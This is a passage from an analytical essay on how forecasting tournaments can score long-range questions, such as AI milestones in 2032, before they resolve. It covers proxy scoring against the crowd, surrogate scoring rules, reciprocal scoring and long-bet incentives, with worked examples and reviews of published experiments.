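Merkle and colleagues found that most of their tests were more informative about weak forecasters than strong ones. Their model shows how this can happen. It treats a person's expected score on a test as

expected score = 1/(1 + e^−(*b* + *aθ*)),

where *θ* is the person's ability in standard deviations from the average, *b* is how easy the test is, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Take a fairly easy test with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2. Someone one standard deviation below average can expect 27% of the marks and an average person 73%, a gap that is hard to miss. Someone one standard deviation above average can expect 95%, and someone two above 99%. A careless slip could hide that difference. The model also treated anyone who beat the highest score in the first sample as if they had only equalled it.

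Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, so a funder who kept only the top quarter of applicants would turn away a third of the superforecasters. But if 2% of applicants were as good as superforecasters, they would make up about 5% of those who passed. Leech and colleagues describe a puzzle in which people choose the two pieces of evidence they would need to judge a claim. Superforecasters chose a correct pair 41% of the time, barely more than the 36% for ordinary forecasters.

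*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also reports that the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. This could mean that good forecasters are more common than the tournaments suggested. It could also mean that the very best forecasters have little chance to stand out on questions about economic figures a month or two ahead, because a person can do well on them by staying close to the latest figure and knowing how much it usually moves.

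That approach is less likely to work for AI in 2032, and the evidence for these tests comes mostly from questions that resolved within months. Atanasov and Himmelstein's collection includes a rare comparison of short-term and long-term accuracy, from Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. The correlation between short-term and long-term performance was 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for the ability to separate events from non-events. But both correlations compare one forecasting record with another, and a puzzle score is less direct evidence of long-term accuracy than a short-term forecasting record.

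A sign of skill in one setting may not predict skill in another. In the same study, experts who drew on many ideas were better calibrated than those with one big theory, with a correlation of about 0.3. But Mellers and colleagues found no significant relation between this thinking style and accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

We can roughly estimate how well puzzle scores predict long-range skill by assuming again that short-range and long-range skill have a correlation of 0.5, and that puzzle scores are related to long-range skill only through short-range skill. In the general public, where puzzle scores have a correlation of 0.67 with short-range skill, their correlation with long-range skill would be about 0.67 × 0.5, or 0.34. Someone in the top 2% on the puzzles could then expect to be better at long-range forecasting than about 75% of people. In a group like the Good Judgment Project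 volunteers, where the correlation with short-range skill was 0.27, someone in the top 2% could expect to be better than only about 61% of the group.

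## Can forecasters be scored against the crowd?

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared signs of forecasting skill and found that closeness to the crowd forecast was the best one that doesn't require knowing outcomes. An organiser can measure it as soon as a reasonable number of people have answered a question, even one about 2040. Researchers call this proxy scoring because the crowd forecast stands in for the unknown outcome.

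The organiser collects forecasts on a question without letting people see each other's answers, and combines them into a crowd forecast *c*. Someone who reported *p* gets a penalty of (*p* − *c*)², which is the Brier score with the crowd forecast in place of the outcome (1 or 0). If the crowd forecast is 60%, a person who said 70% gets 0.01 and a person who said 30% gets 0.09. The organiser averages these penalties over many questions. The crowd forecast has to stay secret until all the answers are in, because anyone who saw it could copy it and get a penalty of zero.

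Scoring forecasters on how closely they agree with the crowd can help identify good ones. When people make separate errors, some too high and some too low, the errors partly cancel in the average, so the crowd forecast is usually more accurate than most of the people in it. Someone who is regularly close to the crowd forecast is then probably close to the truth as well.

### Why agreement can indicate accuracy

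Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when an honest forecast still gets the best expected score. As before, let *q* be the true chance of the event. The crowd forecast has some luck in it, since a slightly different group of people would have produced a slightly different number. A forecaster's expected penalty is

E[(*p* − *c*)²] = (*p* − E[*c*])² + Var(*c*),

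where E[*c*] is the average crowd forecast over many such groups, and Var(*c*) is its variance, the average squared distance from that average. If the crowd is unbiased, E[*c*] equals *q* and the expected penalty becomes

(*p* − *q*)² + Var(*c*).

As with the Brier score, only the first term depends on the forecaster's report, so honesty is still the best strategy and more accurate forecasters still score better on average.

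The second term is now Var(*c*), where in the Brier score it was *q*(1 − *q*). Var(*c*) is never larger than *q*(1 − *q*) and is usually much smaller, because crowd forecasts rarely jump between 0 and 100% as outcomes do. Luck therefore affects the scores less, and an organiser needs fewer questions to tell forecasters apart. For events with a 50% chance, it took 784 resolved questions to tell the person who always says 45% from the one who always says 65%. The outcomes of such events have a standard deviation of 0.5. If an unbiased crowd's forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.1, a fifth as large, about 31 questions would be enough.

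*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a simulation in which, under some conditions, crowd forecasts were a more reliable guide to the best possible forecast than single outcomes. In a study with 894 participants, comparing forecasters with their peers also measured forecasting ability more efficiently than comparing their forecasts with real outcomes.

### When the crowd is wrong

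This depends on the crowd being unbiased. If its forecasts are off by *b* on average, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q* − *b*)² + Var(*c*), which is lowest when a forecaster reports *q* + *b*, so forecasters get better scores for sharing the crowd's bias.

Suppose an AI milestone has a true chance of 60%, but the crowd forecast is 20%. Three people might score as follows:

| Forecast | Proxy score | Expected Brier score |
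|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| 20%, the same as the crowd | 0 | 0.40 |

The forecaster who gave exactly the right probability gets by far the worst proxy score. More questions won't correct this if the crowd makes the same kind of error on all of them, because averaging reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove a shared bias.

Scoring forecasts against the crowd ranks some pairs correctly even when the crowd is badly biased. In each pair, the forecast closer to the crowd's gets the better proxy score, and the one closer to the true chance gets the better expected Brier score. These are the same forecast as long as the crowd's forecast and the true chance lie on the same side of the midpoint between the two forecasts being compared. If the true chance is 60% and the crowd's forecast is 20%, the proxy score correctly ranks 65% above 95%, and 15% above 1%.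 But it wrongly ranks 25% above 60%, because the midpoint of that pair falls between the crowd's forecast and the true chance. Proxy scores can therefore expose wild forecasts even when the crowd is far off, but they penalise forecasters who have noticed the crowd's mistake.

### Do proxy scores pick out better forecasters?

For their test, Witkowski and colleagues took the average forecast *m* and pushed it towards 0 or 100%, using the formula *m*²/(*m*² + (1 − *m*)²). This turns 70% into 84% and 20% into 6%. The adjustment makes sense when people hold different evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. Two people each flip it once in private, and both see heads. Each should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 68%, but their combined evidence supports 76%. If they had both watched the same flip,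 68% would be right. People forecasting distant AI milestones may all be looking at the same few trends, in which case the adjustment could make a shared error worse.

The data came from the third year of the Good Judgment Project, whose participants were competing on real accuracy and so had no reason to imitate the crowd. Witkowski and colleagues found 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, they repeatedly drew two separate sets of 30 questions at random. They calculated proxy scores on one set, using forecasts from each question's first week, and checked who was more accurate on the other. The forecaster with the better proxy score was more accurate 65% of the time. When the researchers used real outcomes for both sets, the same forecaster did better on both 71% of the time.

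Luck affects who wins on 30 questions, so these figures understate how often each method identified the better forecaster. If the winner on 30 questions is truly better with probability *w*, the same forecaster will win on two separate sets with probability *w*² + (1 − *w*)². Setting this equal to 0.71 gives a *w* of about 0.82. Similar reasoning gives 0.73 for proxy scores.

With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than scores based on real outcomes, as expected from a less noisy measure. With more questions, they fell behind and seemed to be levelling off, which suggests that the crowd was somewhat biased.

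An organiser can also calculate proxy scores on the questions of interest while they are still open. When Witkowski and colleagues compared 210 pairs of forecasters this way, the one with the better proxy score was more accurate on those questions 71% of the time. Scores based on real outcomes from 30 other questions were no better at identifying the more accurate forecaster. However, the 210 pairs could come from as few as 21 people, all of them unusually active. The average forecaster in the data had answered only about 13 questions.

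In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) ran an experiment in which everyone answered the same questions at the same times, so nobody could gain by waiting for news. According to their slides, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, they recruited 406 people online, and 175 completed all five rounds of questions about the economy, politics and COVID-19. The questions included where the Dow Jones index would close on 4 November 2020 and who would win that year's presidential election.

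The researchers mainly used the expected Brier score, which is the score a person would get on average if the crowd forecast were the true probability. For a yes-or-no question it equals (*p* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*), where *p* is the person's forecast and *c* is the crowd's. The second term is the same for everyone who answers a question at the same time, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Across 11 questions, these scores had a correlation of 0.66 with people's real Brier scores. To test whether scores on some questions predicted accuracy on others, the researchers split the 11 into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the average correlation as 0.43, which is equivalent to picking the better of two people about 64% of the time. Real accuracy on the first group would have predicted accuracy on the second only slightly better. But the splits reuse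 the same 11 questions, several of which depended on the pandemic or the election, so they are much weaker evidence than 462 independent tests would be.

Himmelstein and colleagues then ranked people by their scores so far and looked at the top person's forecasts in the next round. This person was far more accurate than most individuals, and about as accurate as the average forecast of a much larger random group. The same person ranked first every time, so the result could have been luck, but people drawn at random from the top 50 also did well, mainly because the selection had removed people who made large errors. Proxy scores were less useful for telling strong forecasters apart, and averaging only the top scorers' forecasts gave no clear improvement over larger random groups.

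We would expect this from the arithmetic, since a forecaster who is always close to the crowd will be about as accurate as the crowd. Proxy scores can help a funder who can afford only a handful of forecasters get most of the benefit of a large group. They are much less likely to help the funder find someone who would beat the group by disagreeing with it.

Atanasov and Himmelstein predicted accuracy better by combining several signs. In their Good Judgment Project data, the most accurate people tended to make first forecasts that were close to the crowd but fairly confident, and then to update often in small steps. A first forecast's closeness to the crowd still helped predict accuracy even when the researchers knew how accurate someone had been on dozens of other questions. They expect intersubjective scores to be the most valuable kind in a tournament about existential risk with questions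 running up to 100 years, but they base this judgement on questions that lasted about three months.

### Correcting for other forecasters' errors

If an organiser knew how often the other forecasters were wrong, they could correct for this when scoring someone against the crowd. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) gives a way to estimate that error rate without knowing any outcomes.

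For each question, their method picks another forecaster at random and turns that person's forecast into a yes or a no. A forecast of 70%, for example, becomes a yes with a probability of 70%. This reference answer is sometimes wrong. Call the chance of a no when the event happens *e*₁, and the chance of a yes when it does not *e*₀. Let *S*₁ be the Brier score that the forecast being graded would get if the event happened, and *S*₀ the score if it did not. The corrected score is

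((1 − *e*₀)*S*₁ − *e*₁*S*₀)/(1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if the reference answer is yes,

((1 − *e*₁)*S*₀ − *e*₀*S*₁)/(1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if it is no.

If a forecaster reports 80%, *S*₁ is 0.04 and *S*₀ is 0.64. With error rates of *e*₁ = 0.3 and *e*₀ = 0.1, the corrected score is −0.26 when the reference answer is yes and 0.74 when it is no. If the event is going to happen, the reference answer will be yes 70% of the time, and the average corrected score is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04. If the event is not going to happen, the average is 0.1 × (−0.26) + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.64. In both cases, the average equals the Brier score that the real outcome would have given. Individual scores are noisier, and the noise grows as the reference answers become less informative. If *e*₁ and *e*₀ add up to 1, the reference answers contain no information and the correction is impossible.

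The organiser can estimate the error rates from how often forecasters agree. Suppose that 40% of the events in a large set will happen and that forecasters have the error rates above. A randomly chosen forecaster will answer yes on 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 34% of questions. Two forecasters will both answer yes on 0.4 × 0.7² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 20.2%, and three will all answer yes on 13.8%. If their answers were unrelated to the outcomes and to each other, two would both answer yes on only 0.34², or about 12%. The organiser can observe the first three percentages and use them to solve for three unknowns: the two error rates and the share of events that will happen.

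The equations also have a second solution, in which 60% of the events will happen and the forecasters are mostly wrong. To choose between the two solutions, the organiser has to know whether more or fewer than half of the events will happen, but not the exact share.

The method also assumes that the questions are similar enough to share the same error rates, and that each person approaches every question in the same way. Its most demanding assumption is that forecasters' errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether an event will happen, one person's forecast doesn't help us predict another's. Without independence, extra agreement could come from something other than knowledge of the outcome.

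A shared error breaks this assumption. In the extreme case, everyone reads the same report and answers 0% or 100% depending on what it predicts. Any two or three forecasters then always agree, and the equations give error rates of zero, however often the report is wrong. The correction would change nothing, and a person who rightly distrusted the report would get a bad score.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets: four from the Good Judgment Project, three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and seven of mostly general-knowledge questions. In nine of them, people's corrected scores correlated above 0.8 with their real scores on the same questions. On average, about 40% of the people in the top tenth by corrected Brier score were also in the top tenth by real Brier score. With only four or five forecasts per question, the correction became less reliable, and simple proxy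 scoring reached correlations above 0.8 in more datasets than the corrected scores did.

In the seven tournament datasets, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of the questions. The main results used each person's last forecast before a question closed, when people knew the most, although using first forecasts lowered the correlations only slightly. These conditions favour any method that relies on other forecasters, and they may not hold for questions about AI in 2032.

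### Are people who disagree with the crowd usually wrong?

When a whole crowd shares an error, scoring forecasters against the crowd penalizes those who avoid it. If the crowd is 20 percentage points too low on every question, a person who always reports the true chance gets an extra penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. Someone who has the same bias as the crowd and also makes random errors of about 15 points gets an extra penalty of only 0.15², or about 0.02. If both were scored against real outcomes, the second person's penalty would be 0.06 higher on average.

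In a tournament about elections and commodity prices, the crowd will probably be too high on some questions and too low on others, so scoring against it won't penalize the same forecasters every time. On AI questions, a crowd that misjudges the general pace of progress will usually be wrong in the same direction. When crowds underestimated that pace, forecasters who expected faster progress would have had poor proxy scores on question after question.

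Paying people by proxy score could make this worse. Anyone who expected to disagree with the crowd would have a reason to move towards it, and the crowd forecast would then lose whatever that person knew. If everyone said 50% on every question, they would all get perfect scores. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe the evidence on whether it matters in practice as mixed. Their own test covered only how well proxy scores identify good forecasters, not how people behave when their pay depends on them. (Reciprocal scoring goes further and makes predicting other people the stated task.)

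A defender of proxy scoring can reply that most forecasters who are far from the crowd are wrong, and that those who turn out to be right are often lucky. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* uses a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because people who often make extreme forecasts will occasionally get one right, while careful forecasters will rarely make one. Two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts fitted this pattern.

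Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives an example from forecasts published in the *Wall Street Journal*. When most forecasters expected low inflation, Sung Won Sohn and a few others correctly predicted high inflation. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

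The reply is a good reason to use proxy scores when choosing a panel. Suppose 20% of applicants are careless, 5% have noticed something important that everyone else missed, and both groups' forecasts are equally far from the crowd's. Rejecting everyone that far away removes four careless people for each perceptive one, so the average quality of the panel will probably rise. But the panel will have nobody to correct the crowd's mistake, and its forecasts will look more certain because the remaining members agree.

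Sohn's earlier results, unlike his distance from the consensus, gave a reason to think that his success was luck. A funder can likewise check whether someone who disagrees with the crowd about AI in 2032 has done well on questions that have already resolved. Those results may not settle a disagreement about how fast AI will progress over the next six years, but the crowd forecast certainly can't, because its accuracy is what's in dispute.

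## What happens when forecasters predict each other's forecasts?

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method of the same name for questions that won't be answered for decades, if ever. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into teams that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

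The penalty is the same as in proxy scoring, except that the other team's median replaces the crowd forecast. The organiser can therefore pay everyone the same week, even for a question about 2040. Members of a team can share research and see each other's forecasts, because they are scored against the other team's median.

Ideally, forecasters expect the other team to be capable and to try hard. If they do, the best way to predict that team's median forecast is to estimate the truth as well as possible.

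### Beauty contests and truth serums

The economist John Maynard Keynes described a less hopeful version of this game in *The general theory of employment, interest, and money* (1936). He compared professional investors to readers entering a newspaper competition to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choices came closest to the average choice, so nobody gained by picking the faces they found prettiest. Instead, each reader tried to guess what the others would pick, knowing that the others were doing the same.

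*Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a contest in which teams predict each other's forecasts of whether nuclear war will destroy civilisation by 2100. The teams might all settle on the most accurate answer, since it is an obvious one to coordinate on, or on a round number that has nothing to do with nuclear war.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a way to reward people who hold a minority view. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. The best scores go to answers that are more common than people predicted. If people expect 20% of the group to answer yes and 30% do, a yes earns a good score even though most people said no. Someone who believes the answer is yes will usually take their own view as a sign that yes is more common than others realise, so they expect to score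 best by answering yes.

There is little evidence that this works in practice, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check. Most experiments on the truth serum told people that honesty would pay without explaining the scoring, so they tested that assurance rather than the scoring. In one study of long-term energy price forecasts, the method gave high scores to experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, but negative scores to those who expected a rise of 26% to 50%, which makes no sense as a measure of accuracy.

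Reciprocal scoring is much easier to explain than the truth serum. It also works for probabilities and quantities, while the truth serum needs a fixed list of answers. But it lacks the truth serum's protection for minority views.

### Why would anyone do the hard work?

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't see each other's answers, and they win a large prize only if all three match.

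The game has three obvious equilibria: everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. If Bob and Charlie are going to say 0, for example, Anna loses the prize by saying anything else. The organiser can't rule out the lazy answers of 0 and 100 million by setting a minimum, because the exercise is meant to find out that careful work leads to 500 million.

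The proposed remedy is to include one person who always does the work. Suppose Anna does, Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, and everyone believes careful work leads to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by saying 500 million, so they have a reason to do the work themselves. Karger and colleagues conclude that the careful outcome is the only equilibrium left, even with a million forecasters.

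That conclusion is too strong, because Anna's diligence is enough only if Bob and Charlie also trust each other to respond to it. If Bob expects Charlie to say 0, nothing Bob answers will make all three forecasts match, so he may as well skip the work too.

In a real tournament, the organiser pays for closeness to the other team's median, and one careful person has little effect on a median. If eleven members of a team answer 0 and Anna answers 500 million, the median is 0. Astral Codex Ten's suggestion of adding one outside expert has the same weakness. The method works only if most of the team is conscientious and the other team knows it. This is why Karger and colleagues want to use forecasters with strong public records. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a later post on the same blog, says that superforecasters are all good, all know this about each other, and all know that the others know.

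### When is the honest answer the best one?

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Let *θ* be the best possible forecast, which nobody knows. Each forecaster puts in effort *e* at a cost *C*(*e*) and gets an estimate of *θ* that is right on average, with a variance of 1/*e*, so more effort brings a more precise estimate. The forecaster then reports *f*. If *f̄* is the average of everyone's reports, the forecaster's satisfaction is

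*U* = −*α*(*f* − *θ*)² − *π*(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*).

Here *α* is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and *π* is the size of the prize for being close to the others. Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives the best report:

*f* = (*α*E[*θ*] + *π*E[*f̄*])/(*α* + *π*),

where both expectations depend on what the forecaster has learned. The best report is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what they expect others to say. Someone who believes 500 million, expects an average of 300 million and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should report (500 + 3 × 300)/4 = 350 million.

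In the model, however, the two expectations are equal. Everyone's estimate is right on average, so a forecaster whose own estimate is 500 million expects the others to average 500 million too, and reporting that number satisfies both motives. A larger prize also brings more effort. If each unit of *e* is equally hard to add, a prize that matters to forecasters three times as much as the truth makes them put in twice the effort they would with no prize, which halves the variance of their error.

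All of this depends on estimates being right on average. If everyone's research leads them to the same wrong number, they will report it honestly and, as with proxy scoring, the scores won't reveal the mistake.

The result also requires that forecasters have no information besides their own independent research. It changes if they share a source. For example, if a well-known report predicts 100 million deaths and Anna's own, equally reliable research points to 500 million, her best estimate is 300 million. But the other forecasters have all read the report and none have seen her research, so she expects their average to be below 300 million. If everyone cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth, and everyone reasons this way, Anna does best by submitting about 167 million. If they care only about the prize, she does best by submitting 100 million, and the forecasts contain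 no information beyond what was in the report.

Lehmann describes a related proof by Waggoner and Chen that when people are paid for matching each other, an organiser can learn at most what they all know in common.

### Does the incentive make people more accurate?

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, they recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and excluded 195 who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. The remaining 1,284 answered ten questions about 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each question, they gave five numbers that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The 50% number was their best guess.

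The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. Everyone received $5 for taking part, and five people in each group could win $100. In the Brier group, the prizes went to those whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. In the control group, the researchers picked the winners at random.

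The researchers combined questions about oil and temperature by taking each person's squared error, subtracting the control group's average and dividing by the control group's standard deviation. Lower scores are better. A few very bad forecasts raised the averages, so the typical member of the control group scored below zero.

| Group | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, all five numbers | Median time in minutes |
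|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The reciprocal group's best guesses were clearly better than the control group's (*p* = 0.001) and about as good as the Brier group's (*p* = 0.40). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same. The reciprocal and Brier groups spent about as long on the survey and consulted a similar number of sources. A smaller trial almost a year earlier also found no significant difference in accuracy between the two methods.

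The two methods may still differ in accuracy, even though the difference between them was not statistically significant. The average error, as opposed to the median, was 0.18 lower than the control group's under Brier scoring and 0.12 lower under reciprocal scoring. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two methods runs from about −0.07 to 0.19, so reciprocal scoring could be slightly better than Brier scoring, or it could lose much of the benefit.

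When the researchers counted all five numbers, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (*p* = 0.03). This result is hard to interpret because the measure, which adds up the squared distance from the outcome to each number, favours narrow ranges. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone who answered 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 scores 1,125. Someone who answered 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 scores only 135, although they gave the temperature a 95% chance of exceeding 78. The Brier group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, which could explain at least part of its lead.

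The experiment also differed from the method it was meant to test. People in the reciprocal group were predicting the forecasts of known experts, not those of a team of equals who were trying to predict them in turn, and their instructions said that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so they had no reason to guess what others would forecast. Lehmann considers the design closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. On a question about 2040, the panel could not be paid for accuracy until the outcome was known, which would be too late to be useful.

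Most participants probably gave their own best estimates. On new COVID-19 cases in India, the reciprocal group's median forecast was about 122,000 and the superforecasters' was about 75,000. The Brier group had no reason to imitate the superforecasters, but its median of 118,000 was slightly closer to theirs.

The experiment is good evidence that people work harder and forecast better when they expect a comparison with a respected panel. But all ten questions resolved within four weeks, and participants had a link to past data for each one. Five minutes of research can greatly improve a guess about next month's oil price but may do little for a forecast of AI in 2040. The experiment also compared groups with different incentives, so it doesn't show whether the individuals with the best reciprocal scores were the most accurate, which a funder would need to know when choosing whom to trust.

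### Two teams forecast COVID-19 deaths

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody can ever answer for certain. They asked two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. Eleven of the policies were single measures, such as a national mask mandate, and two were combinations.

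When asking how a mask mandate would affect deaths, the researchers told the teams to imagine that each policy took effect immediately and that everything else stayed the same. If the teams had only been asked to forecast deaths if the government imposes a mandate and deaths if it does not, someone who is sure that masks save lives could have forecast more deaths with a mandate, because a government is more likely to impose one when the pandemic is severe.

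The two teams worked separately for two weeks, and for the first four days forecasters couldn't see even their own teammates' forecasts. Each person's bonus depended on the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's median forecasts. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. Together, they expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths in 2020, about 48,000. They expected no benefit that year from a $20 billion prize for a vaccine.

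The teams had good reason to agree, since they were reading the same epidemiological models and were paid for how close their forecasts were to each other's. Karger and colleagues compared the teams' ranking of policies with later research, with mixed results. Later studies agreed with the forecasters that bans on large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Governments often tried less strict versions than the one in the question, so we can't tell from this comparison who was right. Astral Codex Ten adds that even a perfect match with the best study would not be very impressive, because the forecasters might have found that study and reported its results.

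The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. The forecasters' combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021, their median was about 110,000, and they typically gave a 95% chance that deaths would stay below 300,000. By 29 September, the country had already reported almost 317,000. Reciprocal scoring had encouraged experienced people to research the question, but it did not prevent most of them from making the same large error.

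### Bias, secrets and collusion

After the tournament, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey about whether they had been honest. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Five thought they could spot patterns in how forecasters would answer, four expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

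A forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic about pandemics can earn more by sounding optimistic too. Karger and colleagues anticipated this problem. They reply that copying the bias stops being profitable if everyone has a strong record, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects. That is true only if the other team is unbiased on the question being scored and everyone believes it is. The COVID-19 forecasts show that a team with strong records can still be far too optimistic about an unfamiliar event, and a forecaster who saw this coming would have lost money by reporting it.

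Private information creates a similar difficulty. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team won't find it. Karger and colleagues propose solving this with large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

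That figure depends heavily on the 10%. If each person has a 1% chance instead, the team will miss the article 61% of the time. The chances may not be independent either, since an article that is hard for one person to find is probably hard for everyone. And whoever finds it has to persuade enough teammates to move the median. A larger team doesn't help with confidential information. Someone at an AI company who has seen unpublished results would do best to ignore them when answering, unless they expected the other team to have seen similar ones. Astral Codex Ten gives the extreme case of a forecaster who overhears Vladimir Putin planning a nuclear war for tomorrow and has no incentive to mention it.

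To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest choosing people who care about their reputations, requiring everyone to contribute to their team's discussion, and giving separate prizes for well-argued explanations. These measures seem practical, and the explanations would give readers something to judge besides agreement. But some of the motivation to work carefully would then come from outside the scoring rule.

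Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on their answers with a friend on the other team. An organiser can make this harder by keeping members' names secret, using more than two teams and comparing people with randomly chosen members of other teams. But people don't always need to communicate to coordinate. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers each saw a clue and earned money according to how their reports compared with other people's. Over many rounds, they learned to give matching false reports that earned them more than honest ones. A group on fixed pay was more honest. The game was unusually easy to exploit and honesty took no effort, so the risk may be lower in a tournament with difficult questions. However, Lehmann suspects that skilled forecasters would be better at colluding than ordinary participants.

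### What has later research found?

The 2021 studies are still the main evidence for reciprocal scoring. In the May 2025 version of the review, Lehmann discusses no other experiments on the method and calls for tests with different participants and designs. Skilled forecasters might respond differently from people on Prolific, and experts might hold back information that only they have.

Several experiments on related methods offer indirect support. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found that forecasts of unlikely events were more accurate under proxy scoring than with no incentive, and about as accurate as under Brier scoring. Another experiment described by Lehmann asked people which of two boxes the researchers had chosen. Before answering, they could do unpaid tasks to draw marbles from the chosen box as clues. Those who earned money for the right answer did the most tasks. Those whose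 pay depended on other people's answers did fewer, but more than those on fixed pay, and the extra work improved accuracy.

The evidence is less encouraging for quantities that are harder to predict. Court and colleagues (2018) rewarded people for guessing close to the group's median estimate of how much money new films would make in Australia. The guesses were better than chance but much less accurate than the answers the same people gave when their answers were scored against real takings. The two methods used different films, so one set of questions may have been harder.

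Mandal and colleagues (2020) set out to study long-term forecasting with a mixture of ordinary scoring and comparison with other people. They found that the mixture kept people more engaged and suggested that it would therefore give the best long-term accuracy. Their experiment did not test this on long-term questions, and in every group the average error was larger than random guessing would produce.

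Karger and colleagues argued in 2022 that reciprocal scoring would be worth using for existential risks even if it improved only forecasts one to five years ahead. Testing whether it improves those forecasts would mean randomly assigning skilled forecasters to reciprocal scoring or to no scoring, asking them questions that resolve in several years, and waiting to see which group was more accurate.

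## Can a forecast be paid out on a later forecast?

Reciprocal scoring pays people for predicting what another group thinks now. An organiser could instead pay them according to a later forecast on the same question, made with more information. Something similar already happens in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A trader can buy a contract about 2040 in the hope of selling it for more next year. Two recent proposals, one for people and one for AI models, base payment on a later forecast.

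### What goes wrong when the reward is years away

Long bets tie up money. Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, takes bets that last at least two years. Both sides put up the same amount, and the winner's chosen charity gets both stakes plus half the investment income. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) compares this with simply investing the stake for charity at 7% a year. If $1 grows to *G* dollars by the end of the bet, investing it alone yields *G*, and winning the bet yields 1 + *G*. Betting is therefore worthwhile only for someone whose chance of winning is above

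*G*/(1 + *G*).

The threshold is 60% for a six-year bet, 75% for 16 years and 90% for 32 years. The two people who put the 2032 milestone at 70% and 30% would both still gain by betting against each other. If the question ran until 2040, the threshold would be about 72%, and neither would bet.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) point out in *Self-resolving information markets* that traders also lose interest in distant questions. With play money, traders don't have to tie up their savings, but they still have to care about their points years later. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a top forecaster who did not. The question was whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster wrote that a yes would bring a lot of points, but that a no would probably come only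 in five years, when they would no longer care about the points.

A forecaster who ignores their score if the event doesn't happen has an expected Brier penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)², where *q* is the event's true chance and *p* is the forecast. This is lowest at *p* = 100%, however unlikely the event is. With catastrophes, the incentive is instead to forecast too low. Lehmann describes an expert who estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy but can be paid only if the firm survives. The expert does best by forecasting zero, as does anyone who expects to collect nothing after an AI catastrophe.

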